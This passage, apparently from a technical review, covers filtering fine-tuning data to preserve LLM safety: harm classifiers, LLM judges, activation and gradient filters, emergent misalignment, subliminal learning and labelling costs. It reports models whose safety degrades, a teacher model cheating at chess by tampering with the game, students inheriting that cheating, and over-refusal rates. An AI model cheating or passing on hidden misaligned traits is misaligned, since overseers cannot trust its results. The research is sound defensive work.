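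A filter's score also depends on the test set. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 67.9 on BeaverTails, close to the 67.8 that Lek and colleagues report. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it gives 45.2 and they give 88.6, probably because the test samples were selected or labelled differently.

ShieldGemma 2B scored low mainly because of the threshold used. It ranked the BeaverTails responses well, with an average precision of 86.8 over all possible thresholds, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 it seems to have flagged far too few responses. A developer with some labelled data could have fixed this by lowering the threshold.

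Filters based on activations can have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that use a model's activations to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training. For the Mistral model, the detection rate for one kind of attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples the detector had drawn, while the overall AUROC hardly changed. A filter with a good reported AUROC may therefore still catch little at the threshold a developer uses.

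Qwen3Guard labels borderline content "controversial" and lets the developer treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the prompts in Aegis, a safety dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode did better, with an F1 of 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. The right setting depends on what the developer counts as harmful.

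A classifier's false alarm rate depends heavily on the data. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 0.1% of the questions and responses in five ordinary, harmless datasets. Lek and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5% of these, Qwen3Guard 8B about 20% and WildGuard about 23%. A classifier would probably delete very few samples from a dataset of recipes but many from one about pest control or medicine.

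Lek and colleagues also found that the prompt influenced several classifiers' verdicts on the response. It changed WildGuard's verdict in about 30% of cases, compared with 6% for LLaDA-Guard, the classifier they propose. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the response is under each label, safe and unsafe, and chooses the label that makes it more probable. A filter that is less influenced by the prompt is less likely to delete a good refusal because the prompt was harmful.

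Checking only the questions misses some harmful samples. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), five moderation tools checked the questions from 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged 1,108, or 74%. Some harmful answers follow questions that look innocent, and a filter can catch those only by reading the answer.

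### What the classifiers' mistakes cost

*GradShield* measured how filtering accuracy affects the trained model. It mixed 1,000 harmless training samples, mostly dialogue summaries, with 100 harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully. The rate was 4% before fine-tuning.

| Filter | Direct harmful instructions | Milder toxic conversations |
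|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% |
| *GradShield* | 1% | 6% |

With openly harmful instructions, Llama Guard brought the model almost back to its original safety without any method designed for fine-tuning. OpenAI's tool left the model very unsafe. It did little better when *GradShield* replaced the summaries with other tasks. The rate was 52% with maths problems and between 87% and 98% with news classification and science questions. Even 100 openly harmful samples do severe damage, so a filter that misses a modest share of such samples may not help much. After training on the milder conversations, none of the filters brought the rate fully back to 4%, but those conversations had done much less damage before filtering.

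### What LLM judges catch

A general language model can also act as a judge, and recent ones do this far better than Llama 2 did. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took a majority vote of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters each, and compared it with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language studied. The vote matched the human labels about 94% of the time on average.

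Suppose such a vote were wrong about 6% of harmful samples and 6% of benign ones. In our dataset of 3,000 with λ = 0.3, it would delete 846 harmful samples and 126 benign ones. That would leave 54 harmful samples, or 2.7% of the remaining data, compared with 370 after SAFT. At λ = 0.03, it would delete about 85 of the 90 harmful samples but also 175 benign ones, so about two out of three deletions would be mistakes. That may still be acceptable, since the developer would lose only 6% of the benign data.

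LLM judges agree most when the harm is obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about violence, crime, self-harm and matters such as financial advice. All six rated fewer than 10% of the violent or criminal questions safe. For the advice questions, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81%, partly because one judge put most of them in a "dual use" category. When the judges assessed the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, while the others mostly accepted it. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judges are right.

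Answers that mix help with a warning are harder to classify. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that safety classifiers may misjudge responses that combine a refusal with unsafe assistance. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the model trained on unfiltered data was asked how to steal a car engine. It listed the steps and then warned at length that stealing engines is illegal.

Judges can also fail on unfamiliar text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on the outputs of models under attack and found that the judges often did little better than chance. Attacks can produce garbled text, which is less common in ordinary chat logs, but judges also became less accurate on responses from models other than those used to validate them. The same drop in accuracy could easily happen with fine-tuning data. A developer could check for it by labelling a few hundred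 samples from their own dataset, including some the judge rated safe.

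## Removing samples that look harmless but weaken safety

Safety-degrading samples contain nothing harmful, so a filter that checks only content may miss them. *Follow the Gradient* describes an early demonstration by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who selected 100 harmless samples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on these samples had an attack success rate of more than 70%, compared with 13% for a model fine-tuned on 100 random samples. Many of the selected samples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

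Two separate papers from 2026, both called *DataShield*, propose filters for such samples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published one in June, and Wu, Qi and colleagues published the other in July. The June team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 ordinary samples from Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections, and tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 11% to 61.75% after training on Alpaca and to 80.5% after training on Dolly.

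### What a content filter misses

The June *DataShield* paper also tested whether Llama Guard 3 could find the samples that weaken safety. The classifier gave each sample a probability of being unsafe. The team then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the thousand samples with the highest probabilities and another on the thousand with the lowest, and repeated this with DataShield's own scores. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, where the model's rate before this fine-tuning was 12.75%.

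| The 1,000 samples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.75% | 37.0% |
| Ranked most unsafe by Llama Guard 3 | 43.75% | 82.5% |
| Ranked least unsafe by Llama Guard 3 | 18.75% | 66.75% |
| Ranked most risky by the June *DataShield* | 63.75% | 91.0% |
| Ranked least risky by the June *DataShield* | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The Dolly samples that Llama Guard ranked most unsafe damaged safety far more than random ones did, perhaps because Dolly is not entirely harmless. One answer explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb. But the samples it ranked least unsafe also did more damage than random ones, so deleting only those ranked most unsafe would leave many damaging samples behind.

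### Recognising a harmful request and answering it anyway

Fine-tuning could make a model answer harmful requests because it can no longer tell them from harmless ones, or because it complies more readily with requests it can still identify as harmful. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of both causes in the activations of Llama 3 8B.

They computed two directions in the model's activations. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activation on 100 harmless prompts and on 100 harmful ones. The compliance direction is the difference between the average activation on answers that comply with harmful prompts and on refusals of the same prompts. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so activations could move along one while barely moving along the other.

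The team then compared the model's activations on DirectHarm4 before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The activations had moved a long way along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful prompts but has become more likely to comply with them.

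This fits how SFT works, because almost every sample in a dataset like Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked. But the evidence is only correlational. The team did not test whether reversing the shift in a fine-tuned model would make it refuse again, and this part of the work relied mainly on one model.

### Scoring samples by compliance

If the problem is a shift towards compliance, a filter can estimate how far each sample would push the model that way. The June method does this in five steps:

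1. Take 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Run both through the model and average the activations over each answer.
2. At every layer, subtract the mean for the refusals from the mean for the complying answers. The result is the compliance direction, v.
3. Choose the layer where v separates the two kinds of answer most cleanly, which means that most of the variation along v lies between the groups and little within them. This was layer 14 for both Llama models and layer 19 for Qwen 2.5.
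4. Give each training sample the filter score s = (h_stored − h_own) · v, where h_stored is the average activation over the response in the dataset and h_own is the average over the response the model would have written itself.
5. Delete the samples with the highest scores.

In this invented example, each activation has only two values. Let v be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the model's own response to each of two prompts lies at (1, 1), which is 1.4 along v. The first prompt asks whether cats have wings. The stored answer, a short "no", lies at (1, 0.5), which is 1.0 along v, so its score is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4. The second prompt asks for party ideas. Its long, eager stored answer lies at (2, 3), which is 3.6 along v, so its score is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2, and the filter would delete this sample first.

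The compliance direction comes from labelled reference answers, so a difference in topic can't mislead it as easily as it can mislead SAFT.

Step 4 replaces h_own with the activation at the last token of the prompt, because writing a new response to every prompt would take too long. To check this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared each dataset's average score with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant its answers were, and found a correlation above 0.9. This was an easy test because the datasets included sets of refusals and sets of stock phrases such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". It doesn't show that the scores correctly rank samples within one ordinary dataset. The experiment with the thousand highest-scoring and thousand lowest-scoring samples is better evidence for that.

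The filter also removes some kinds of task more than others. On Dolly, the highest-scoring samples were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while the lowest-scoring were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Aggressive filtering could therefore produce a safe model with little training in open-ended conversation. The June paper measured only safety, so it can't show how serious this loss would be.

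### LARF and SEAL

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar method called LARF. It compares the activation at the end of each sample with two averages, one for harmful instructions with harmful answers and one for the same instructions with refusals. A sample scores high if its activation is more similar to the harmful average. The reference set contains 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories. LARF also needs 110 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill time", to choose a layer. Li and colleagues strengthened and weakened each layer in turn and picked the one that most changed how often the model refused these prompts.

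Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca samples with the highest LARF scores raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 samples with the lowest scores reduced the rate to 0%.

The gains were much smaller when Li and colleagues used LARF to filter narrower datasets. They deleted 2,000 of 10,000 samples and compared the result with random deletion. For Llama 3.1 trained on code, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 10.25% with LARF and 14.5% with random deletion. With maths data, it was 14.5% for both. For Llama 3 70B trained on medical questions, it was 55.75% with LARF and 56.5% with random deletion. Task performance hardly changed. A filter that is good at finding the worst thousand samples in a large general dataset can still do little for a developer with a specialised one.

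SEAL, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), learns which samples to favour by checking whether a model trained on them also does well on a separate safe dataset. Li and colleagues tested SEAL with a safe dataset of more than 100,000 samples, and they argue that a set this large inevitably includes some samples that weaken safety.

*DataShield*, published in June, compared all three filters on the same task. Each filter removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 samples. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

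| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All data | SEAL | LARF | June *DataShield* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 15.0% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 66.75% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
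| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 55.25% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

This comparison has no control that removes samples at random, but a weaker filter is a rough substitute. GradSafe, which scores samples by their gradients, removed the same number of samples and reduced the rate for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca only from 61.75% to 58.25%. Training on less data therefore can't explain most of the improvement from the better filters.

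None of the filters made a model trained on Dolly nearly as safe as it was before that training. Adding safety samples may work better than removing data. In *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 13.7% of the time on average after 1% of carefully chosen safety samples were added to the data for seven tasks, compared with 59.23% when the samples were chosen randomly.

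The methods differ more in running time than in results. SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs to score 10,000 Alpaca samples. On a single GPU, the June *DataShield* took half an hour and LARF about ten minutes. Another set of SEAL's results may be unreliable, because Li and colleagues reported exactly the same attack success rates for models trained on its thousand highest-ranked samples as for models trained on its thousand lowest-ranked, on every model and dataset. That is hardly possible for two different sets of samples, so one set of numbers may have been entered twice.

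### Filtering once for several models

All of these scores come from the model the developer is about to fine-tune, so a developer who reuses a dataset for several models would have to score it again for each one. A sample that passes one model's filter might weaken another model's safety.

*DataShield*, published in July by Wu, Qi and colleagues, therefore combines scores from Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Like LARF, it uses reference data that pairs each harmful instruction with an unsafe answer and a safe answer. For each model, it finds the 16 main directions in the activations for the unsafe answers and the 16 main ones for the safe answers. A sample's score is the share of its activation that lies along the unsafe directions minus the share along the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

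Wu and colleagues tested the filtered data on four other models. After training on all of Alpaca, Phi-3 Medium had an attack success rate of 76.0% on HarmBench. Deleting 20% of the samples at random lowered the rate to 70.2%, and deleting the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to 23.5%. Across the four models, both datasets and two safety tests, the attack success rate with their filter averaged 15.1%, compared with 23.7% for the best rival sample filter. The average score for following general instructions fell only from 68.1% to 67.7%. The main results don't include the four models' attack success rates before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much damage remained.

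The method can also keep a sample and exclude only the riskiest parts of its response from the training loss. This gave almost the same average attack success rate, 14.9%. It could suit a developer with little data to spare.

### Scoring samples by their gradients

Activation filters measure what a sample looks like inside the model. Gradient filters estimate what training on it would do.

Let g(z) be the gradient of the training loss on a sample z, and g(u) the gradient on a known unsafe answer u. A small training step on z changes the weights by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate. The loss on u then changes by approximately

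−η g(u) · g(z)

If the dot product is positive, training on z lowers the loss on u, so the unsafe answer becomes more probable. This is true whatever the topics of z and u. For example, the gradient of a maths answer can point the same way as the gradient of an answer about making weapons.

The difficulty is size. A full gradient has one number for every weight, or about 600 million numbers per sample for even a very small language model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) made the method cheap enough for the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, which has 939,343 samples:

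1. Run a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on each sample and compute gradients only for its last four blocks of layers.
2. Multiply each layer's gradient by fixed random matrices to shrink it to a 32 × 32 grid. This keeps dot products about right on average.
3. Approximate the grid by two lists of 32 numbers, a and b, so that each layer takes up 64 numbers instead of 1,024.
4. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and group these answers into clusters.
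5. Compare each sample with the clusters, and delete the 20% of samples that are most similar to one of them.

The similarity of two samples is the sum, over the layers, of (a · a′)(b · b′), where a and b belong to one sample and a′ and b′ to the other. This equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients, so the full gradients are no longer needed. Scoring all 939,343 samples took just over an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

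Reddy and colleagues settled on four blocks using a maths test rather than a safety test. They checked whether the gradients could predict which test questions a model would newly get right after training. The AUROC was 0.684, so the scores are a fairly rough guide to the effects of individual samples, but they can still be useful for removing a fifth of a very large dataset.

### What SafeTulu achieved

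The filtered dataset, SafeTulu, has about 751,000 samples. Reddy and colleagues trained four models on it and compared them with models trained on other versions of the data. The table shows the attack success rate on GCG, a standard jailbreak test, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
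| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by an LLM judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

*Follow the Gradient* reports a relative reduction of "up to 22%". For Qwen, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, a relative reduction of 22%. The relative reduction was 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for Olmo. The rate also fell by 3 to 7 points for all four models on ActorBreaker, a second and often harder test.

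The larger Llama model's rate fell by 40% in relative terms, but this was a drop of only 4.7 points, and random removal alone lowered the rate by 2 points. The LLM judge came within 1.7 points of SafeTulu. Random removal did not help the three small models. It had helped in the SAFT experiments, probably because deleting samples also shortened the training. Reddy and colleagues list a single number of training steps, so removing samples probably did not shorten the training in their experiments.

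The choice of 20% also favours the gradient filter. With the small Llama model, the team tried several amounts:

| Share removed | LLM judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge worked best when it removed 10% of the samples. The fairest comparison is therefore between 35.0% and 30.3%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 9. When the gradient filter removed 40%, its entire benefit disappeared. Reddy and colleagues think both filters eventually start removing samples that support safety.

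The deleted samples support this explanation. The gradient filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tülu 3 that deal with harmful and adversarial prompts. One deleted sample was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The filter compares samples only with unsafe answers, which a refusal may resemble because it concerns the same subject. The method from He and colleagues subtracts the similarity to known refusals, which should help, but it did worse overall.

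SafeTulu did little harm to capability. On six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, no model's score fell by more than about a point. Qwen's scores rose on all six, in one case by 9 points. On instruction-following, coding and medicine, they rose about as much after random removal, so the filter probably contributed little to those gains. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen gained 5.5 points with SafeTulu and 0.2 with random removal. However, its GSM8K score without filtering varied widely between runs, so chance may explain some of that gain. Over-refusal was already high without filtering, with models trained on all of Tülu 3 refusing between 50% and 71% of the harmless requests in the test. SafeTulu changed this rate by less than 4 points for every model and lowered it for three of the four. Filtering with the LLM judge raised Olmo's rate from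 49.5% to 57.3%.

### No reliable way to spot them by eye

The filters do not all pick out safety-degrading samples with the same visible features. Li and colleagues found that LARF gives high scores to long answers organised point by point. Of the thousand Alpaca samples it scored highest, between 516 and 872 had this form, depending on the model, compared with 276 in an average thousand. They were also more than twice as long as average. The June *DataShield* also picked out long answers.

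The gradient filter in *Follow the Gradient* tended to remove direct answers, which were often short. In six of the dataset's eleven main parts, the samples it deleted were clearly shorter than those it kept. It removed simple requests for a Python function 1.7 times as often as other samples from the same source. It also favoured maths solutions in which the code had crashed, and deleted an exchange in which a user wrote "hi" and the assistant offered to help.

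Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers teach a model to comply immediately, while Li and colleagues suggest that long lists disrupt its habit of giving short refusals. Neither team tested its explanation by removing only samples of that kind and retraining a model. The two teams also used different datasets and different models to score the samples. For now, a developer has to rely on the scores and on safety tests of the trained model.

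### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a harder case. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice. Models did not do this when they were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

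*Follow the Gradient* tested whether gradients could connect the code to the later misbehaviour. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with those of harmful answers from models that were already misbehaving. The AUROC for telling insecure from secure samples was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The Mistral result is striking because the harmful answers were not about code.

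But a filter has to work before the model becomes misaligned. When the team computed the gradients with the original models, the AUROC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, close to guessing. A smaller Qwen model, about the size of the one used to build SafeTulu, scored 0.507. The team also needed examples of the misbehaviour for comparison, and a developer would have those only after training a misaligned model. The method looks more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for preventing one.

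The results also depended on which model did the scoring. The misaligned Mistral model did nearly as well with Qwen's harmful answers (0.832) as with its own. The misaligned Qwen model scored only 0.247 with Mistral's answers, so it ranked the secure code as more dangerous.

A developer who suspected that a dataset contained insecure code could search for it with ordinary security tools. It is harder to know in advance that training on such code, which falls outside a safety classifier's criteria, can affect a model's behaviour in general.

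### Traits with no visible trace

A reader can see the flaws in data that causes emergent misalignment, but would find nothing wrong in the data behind subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They delete every response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

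Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. Deleting the samples that mention a teacher's harmful trait may therefore not be enough to keep the student from acquiring it.

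Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Medium-sized add-ons produced the strongest effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training. With an empty prompt, this fell to 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% from before training.

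Two papers from October 2026 report contrary evidence. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) observed subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model. It also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, although earlier work had suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. When the student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training data order, 19% of students did, and the median increase among those was 0.8 points.

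Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that filtered data can pass on more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions and removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. After training on its number sequences, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which an ordinary text dataset doesn't include, so this result is weaker evidence about filtering a downloaded dataset than the letter-counting result.

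The compliance and gradient filters don't solve this problem, because they need reference examples of the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Egan and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require knowing the trait. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a weight change common to all of them, since a hidden trait should be present every time even though the datasets teach different skills. Removing this shared change suppressed the animal preferences in their tests with almost no loss of task performance. But the method works on the trained weights, and it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. A developer with a single dataset can't use it, and may have to rely on knowing which model wrote the responses and whether that model can be trusted.

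## What the labels cost

The price of a label depends mainly on whether a person or a model makes it and on how much text there is to read. Developers often have to buy new preference data as their model changes, which adds to the cost.

### How developers buy preference data

Lambert describes the usual steps in buying comparisons from people:

1. The developer finds a data vendor or hires its own labellers. Vendors have a limited workforce and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names.
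2. The two sides agree on written instructions, which set priorities and cover difficult cases.
3. Labellers write the prompts, or the developer supplies them.
4. The current model produces two or more responses to each prompt. The developer has to keep it running while the labellers work.
5. Labellers pick the better response, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers train only on which response won.
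6. The vendor delivers a batch every week. The developer trains on it, tests the model and corrects the instructions.

The small contract Lambert gives as an example costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the data should visibly improve the model by week four or five. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that developers throw out much of the first batches. A developer who discards two of six equal batches pays 50% more for each usable label than if it had kept all six. A team new to RLHF may also not be ready to train on the data as it arrives. If so, it has to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in.

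Large projects repeat the cycle many times. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, labellers increasingly rated the two responses as nearly equal, so later comparisons typically provided less information about people's preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference labels. Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved. Labellers could also edit the winning response, which gave a ranking of three responses instead of two.

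### Why preference data goes stale

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that an earlier version of the main model wrote. As reinforcement learning changes the main model, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more labels for the earlier version's responses may not help. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best fit for the old responses, which can be a poor fit for the new ones. Even with unlimited comparisons of old responses and unlimited reinforcement learning, the main model may then never reach the behaviour people would like most.

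In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in production, reward models predicted people's choices in later batches of ordinary chat data with about 55–60% accuracy, and in batches from interactive chats with 50–55%. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch rose once the team added it to the training data. The age of the labels may not fully explain the low accuracy, because later comparisons may also have been harder, as they were for Llama 2.

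Old comparisons are still somewhat useful. Meta trained its Llama 3 reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* also concludes that the mismatch between old and new responses is not the only thing that affects the result, and may not be the main one.

A cleaned fine-tuning dataset stays useful longer than preference labels do. Lambert notes that instruction data doesn't have to come from the model being trained, and a harm label describes the text regardless of which model is trained on it. Developers can therefore clean a dataset once, use it for several models, and label only the samples they add later. But they must relabel the data if the definition of harm changes, and scores for safety-degrading samples can vary between models.

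### The price of a harm label

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human and AI labels for hate speech. Six German speakers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The human labels cost $0.083 per comment and GPT-5.2's cost $0.001. These late-2025 prices exclude the work of designing the task.

The comments were very short; the median length in the collection they came from was 14 words. Workers earned £9 an hour, or about $12, and the recruitment platform's fee raised the cost to about $16 an hour. Because several people labelled some of the comments, the 5,000 comments required about 8,150 judgements. The average judgement took about 11 seconds and cost about five cents.

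A chat sample of several hundred words would take longer to label. If reading and judging it takes a minute, the label costs $0.27 at the same $16 an hour.

AI labels also cost more for longer texts, but they stay cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on commercial prices for Qwen3-32B, an open model, of $0.29 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens. At those prices, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 400 costs about $0.0005 per sample.

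In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on nearly all of these labels and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels costing $316. The AI labels gave better results with three of the four base models. This advantage depended partly on the prompt, which asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. When the prompt combined these into one question, GPT-5.2 labelled far more comments hostile.

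### The price of a preference label

Published prices for one human preference label run from $0.10 to more than $10. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price at about $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10. Feedback from a strong AI model costs less than $0.01.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a much lower price for human labels, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The labellers checked pairs from public datasets, so nobody had to write prompts or run a model to produce responses. Language models checked many of the factual answers in advance, and labellers discarded pairs they couldn't judge. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 people did the work over about nine months, and some were unpaid co-authors. A company that hired a vendor for the same task would probably pay more.

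Banerjee and colleagues use a cost of $1.30 per sample. They calculated it by dividing the cost of an earlier project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples. In that project, crowd workers tried to make language models misbehave. The figure covers only labour and comes from a different kind of task.

Long answers raise the price further. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people read a source document, a difficult question and two long answers before choosing between the answers. Each comparison took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, excluding outliers such as breaks. At $16 an hour, that is $1.86 per comparison. One comparison took more than 35 times as long as one judgement in the hate-speech study, so much of the price difference between preference labels and harm labels comes from the amount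 of reading.

In the same study, labellers who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per comparison, only 9% longer than without the marks. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, which could turn one comparison into about ten preference pairs, at 44 seconds of human time each. Training on these rewrites worked better than training on the plain comparisons, but one rewritten pair per response gave most of the gain, so ten pairs are not ten times as useful as one.

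Vendor fees, management and discarded batches also help to explain the gap between Lambert's prices and the others.

### Scoring samples and losing good ones

A filter that uses activations or gradients needs computing time instead of a label for every sample. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and scoring time grows in proportion to the data, the running times in the previous section imply that scoring 100,000 samples would cost about $5 with LARF, about the same with the gradient method behind SafeTulu, about $15 with the June *DataShield*, and about $2,400 with SEAL.

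False alarms can lead to much greater losses than this. In the hate-speech study, the crowd agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's "hostile" labels, so if a developer deleted every comment with that label, the crowd would have kept 39 of every 100 deleted. The researchers deliberately included many suspected cases, so the share of false alarms could be higher in ordinary data, where real cases are rarer.

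An LLM judge with the 6% error rate assumed earlier would delete 2,820 harmful samples and 5,820 good ones from a dataset of 100,000 samples, of which 3% are harmful. Losing the good samples costs almost nothing if the developer has plenty of similar chat logs, but if people had to write replacements at $10 each, they would cost $58,200. Having people recheck all 8,640 deletions at $0.27 each would cost about $2,300.

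### A budget for 100,000 samples

The budget below is for a developer with an aligned model and 100,000 chat samples. It rests on these assumptions:

- 3% of the samples are harmful.
- A person needs one minute to judge a sample and costs $16 an hour.
- An LLM judge costs $0.001 per sample.
- The filter uses activations, with 500 human labels for choosing its settings and $15 of computing.
- A human preference pair costs $1, and the developer can use every pair it buys.
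- An AI preference pair costs $0.0102, Banerjee and colleagues' figure for helpfulness data. This includes writing the prompt and both responses.
- The budget leaves out written instructions, engineering, training, safety tests and the value of good samples lost.

| Plan | Estimate | Range | What the range reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM harm labels for all samples | $100 | $50–$1,000 | $0.0005 to $0.01 per label |
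| Filter with 500 human labels | $150 | $95–$280 | 300 to 1,000 labels |
| Human harm labels for all samples | $26,700 | $8,300–$53,300 | Price for short comments; two people per sample |
| 10,000 AI preference pairs | $102 | $102–$194 | Chat or summarization data |
| 100,000 AI preference pairs | $1,020 | $1,020–$1,940 | Chat or summarization data |
| 10,000 human preference pairs | $10,000 | $1,000–$100,000 | $0.10 to $10 per pair |
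| 100,000 human preference pairs | $100,000 | $10,000–$1,000,000 | $0.10 to $10 per pair |

Automatic filtering is far cheaper than buying human preferences, which follows from Choi and colleagues' argument. But filtering by hand costs more than buying 10,000 human preference pairs, because every sample needs a label, while the number of preference pairs doesn't depend on the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

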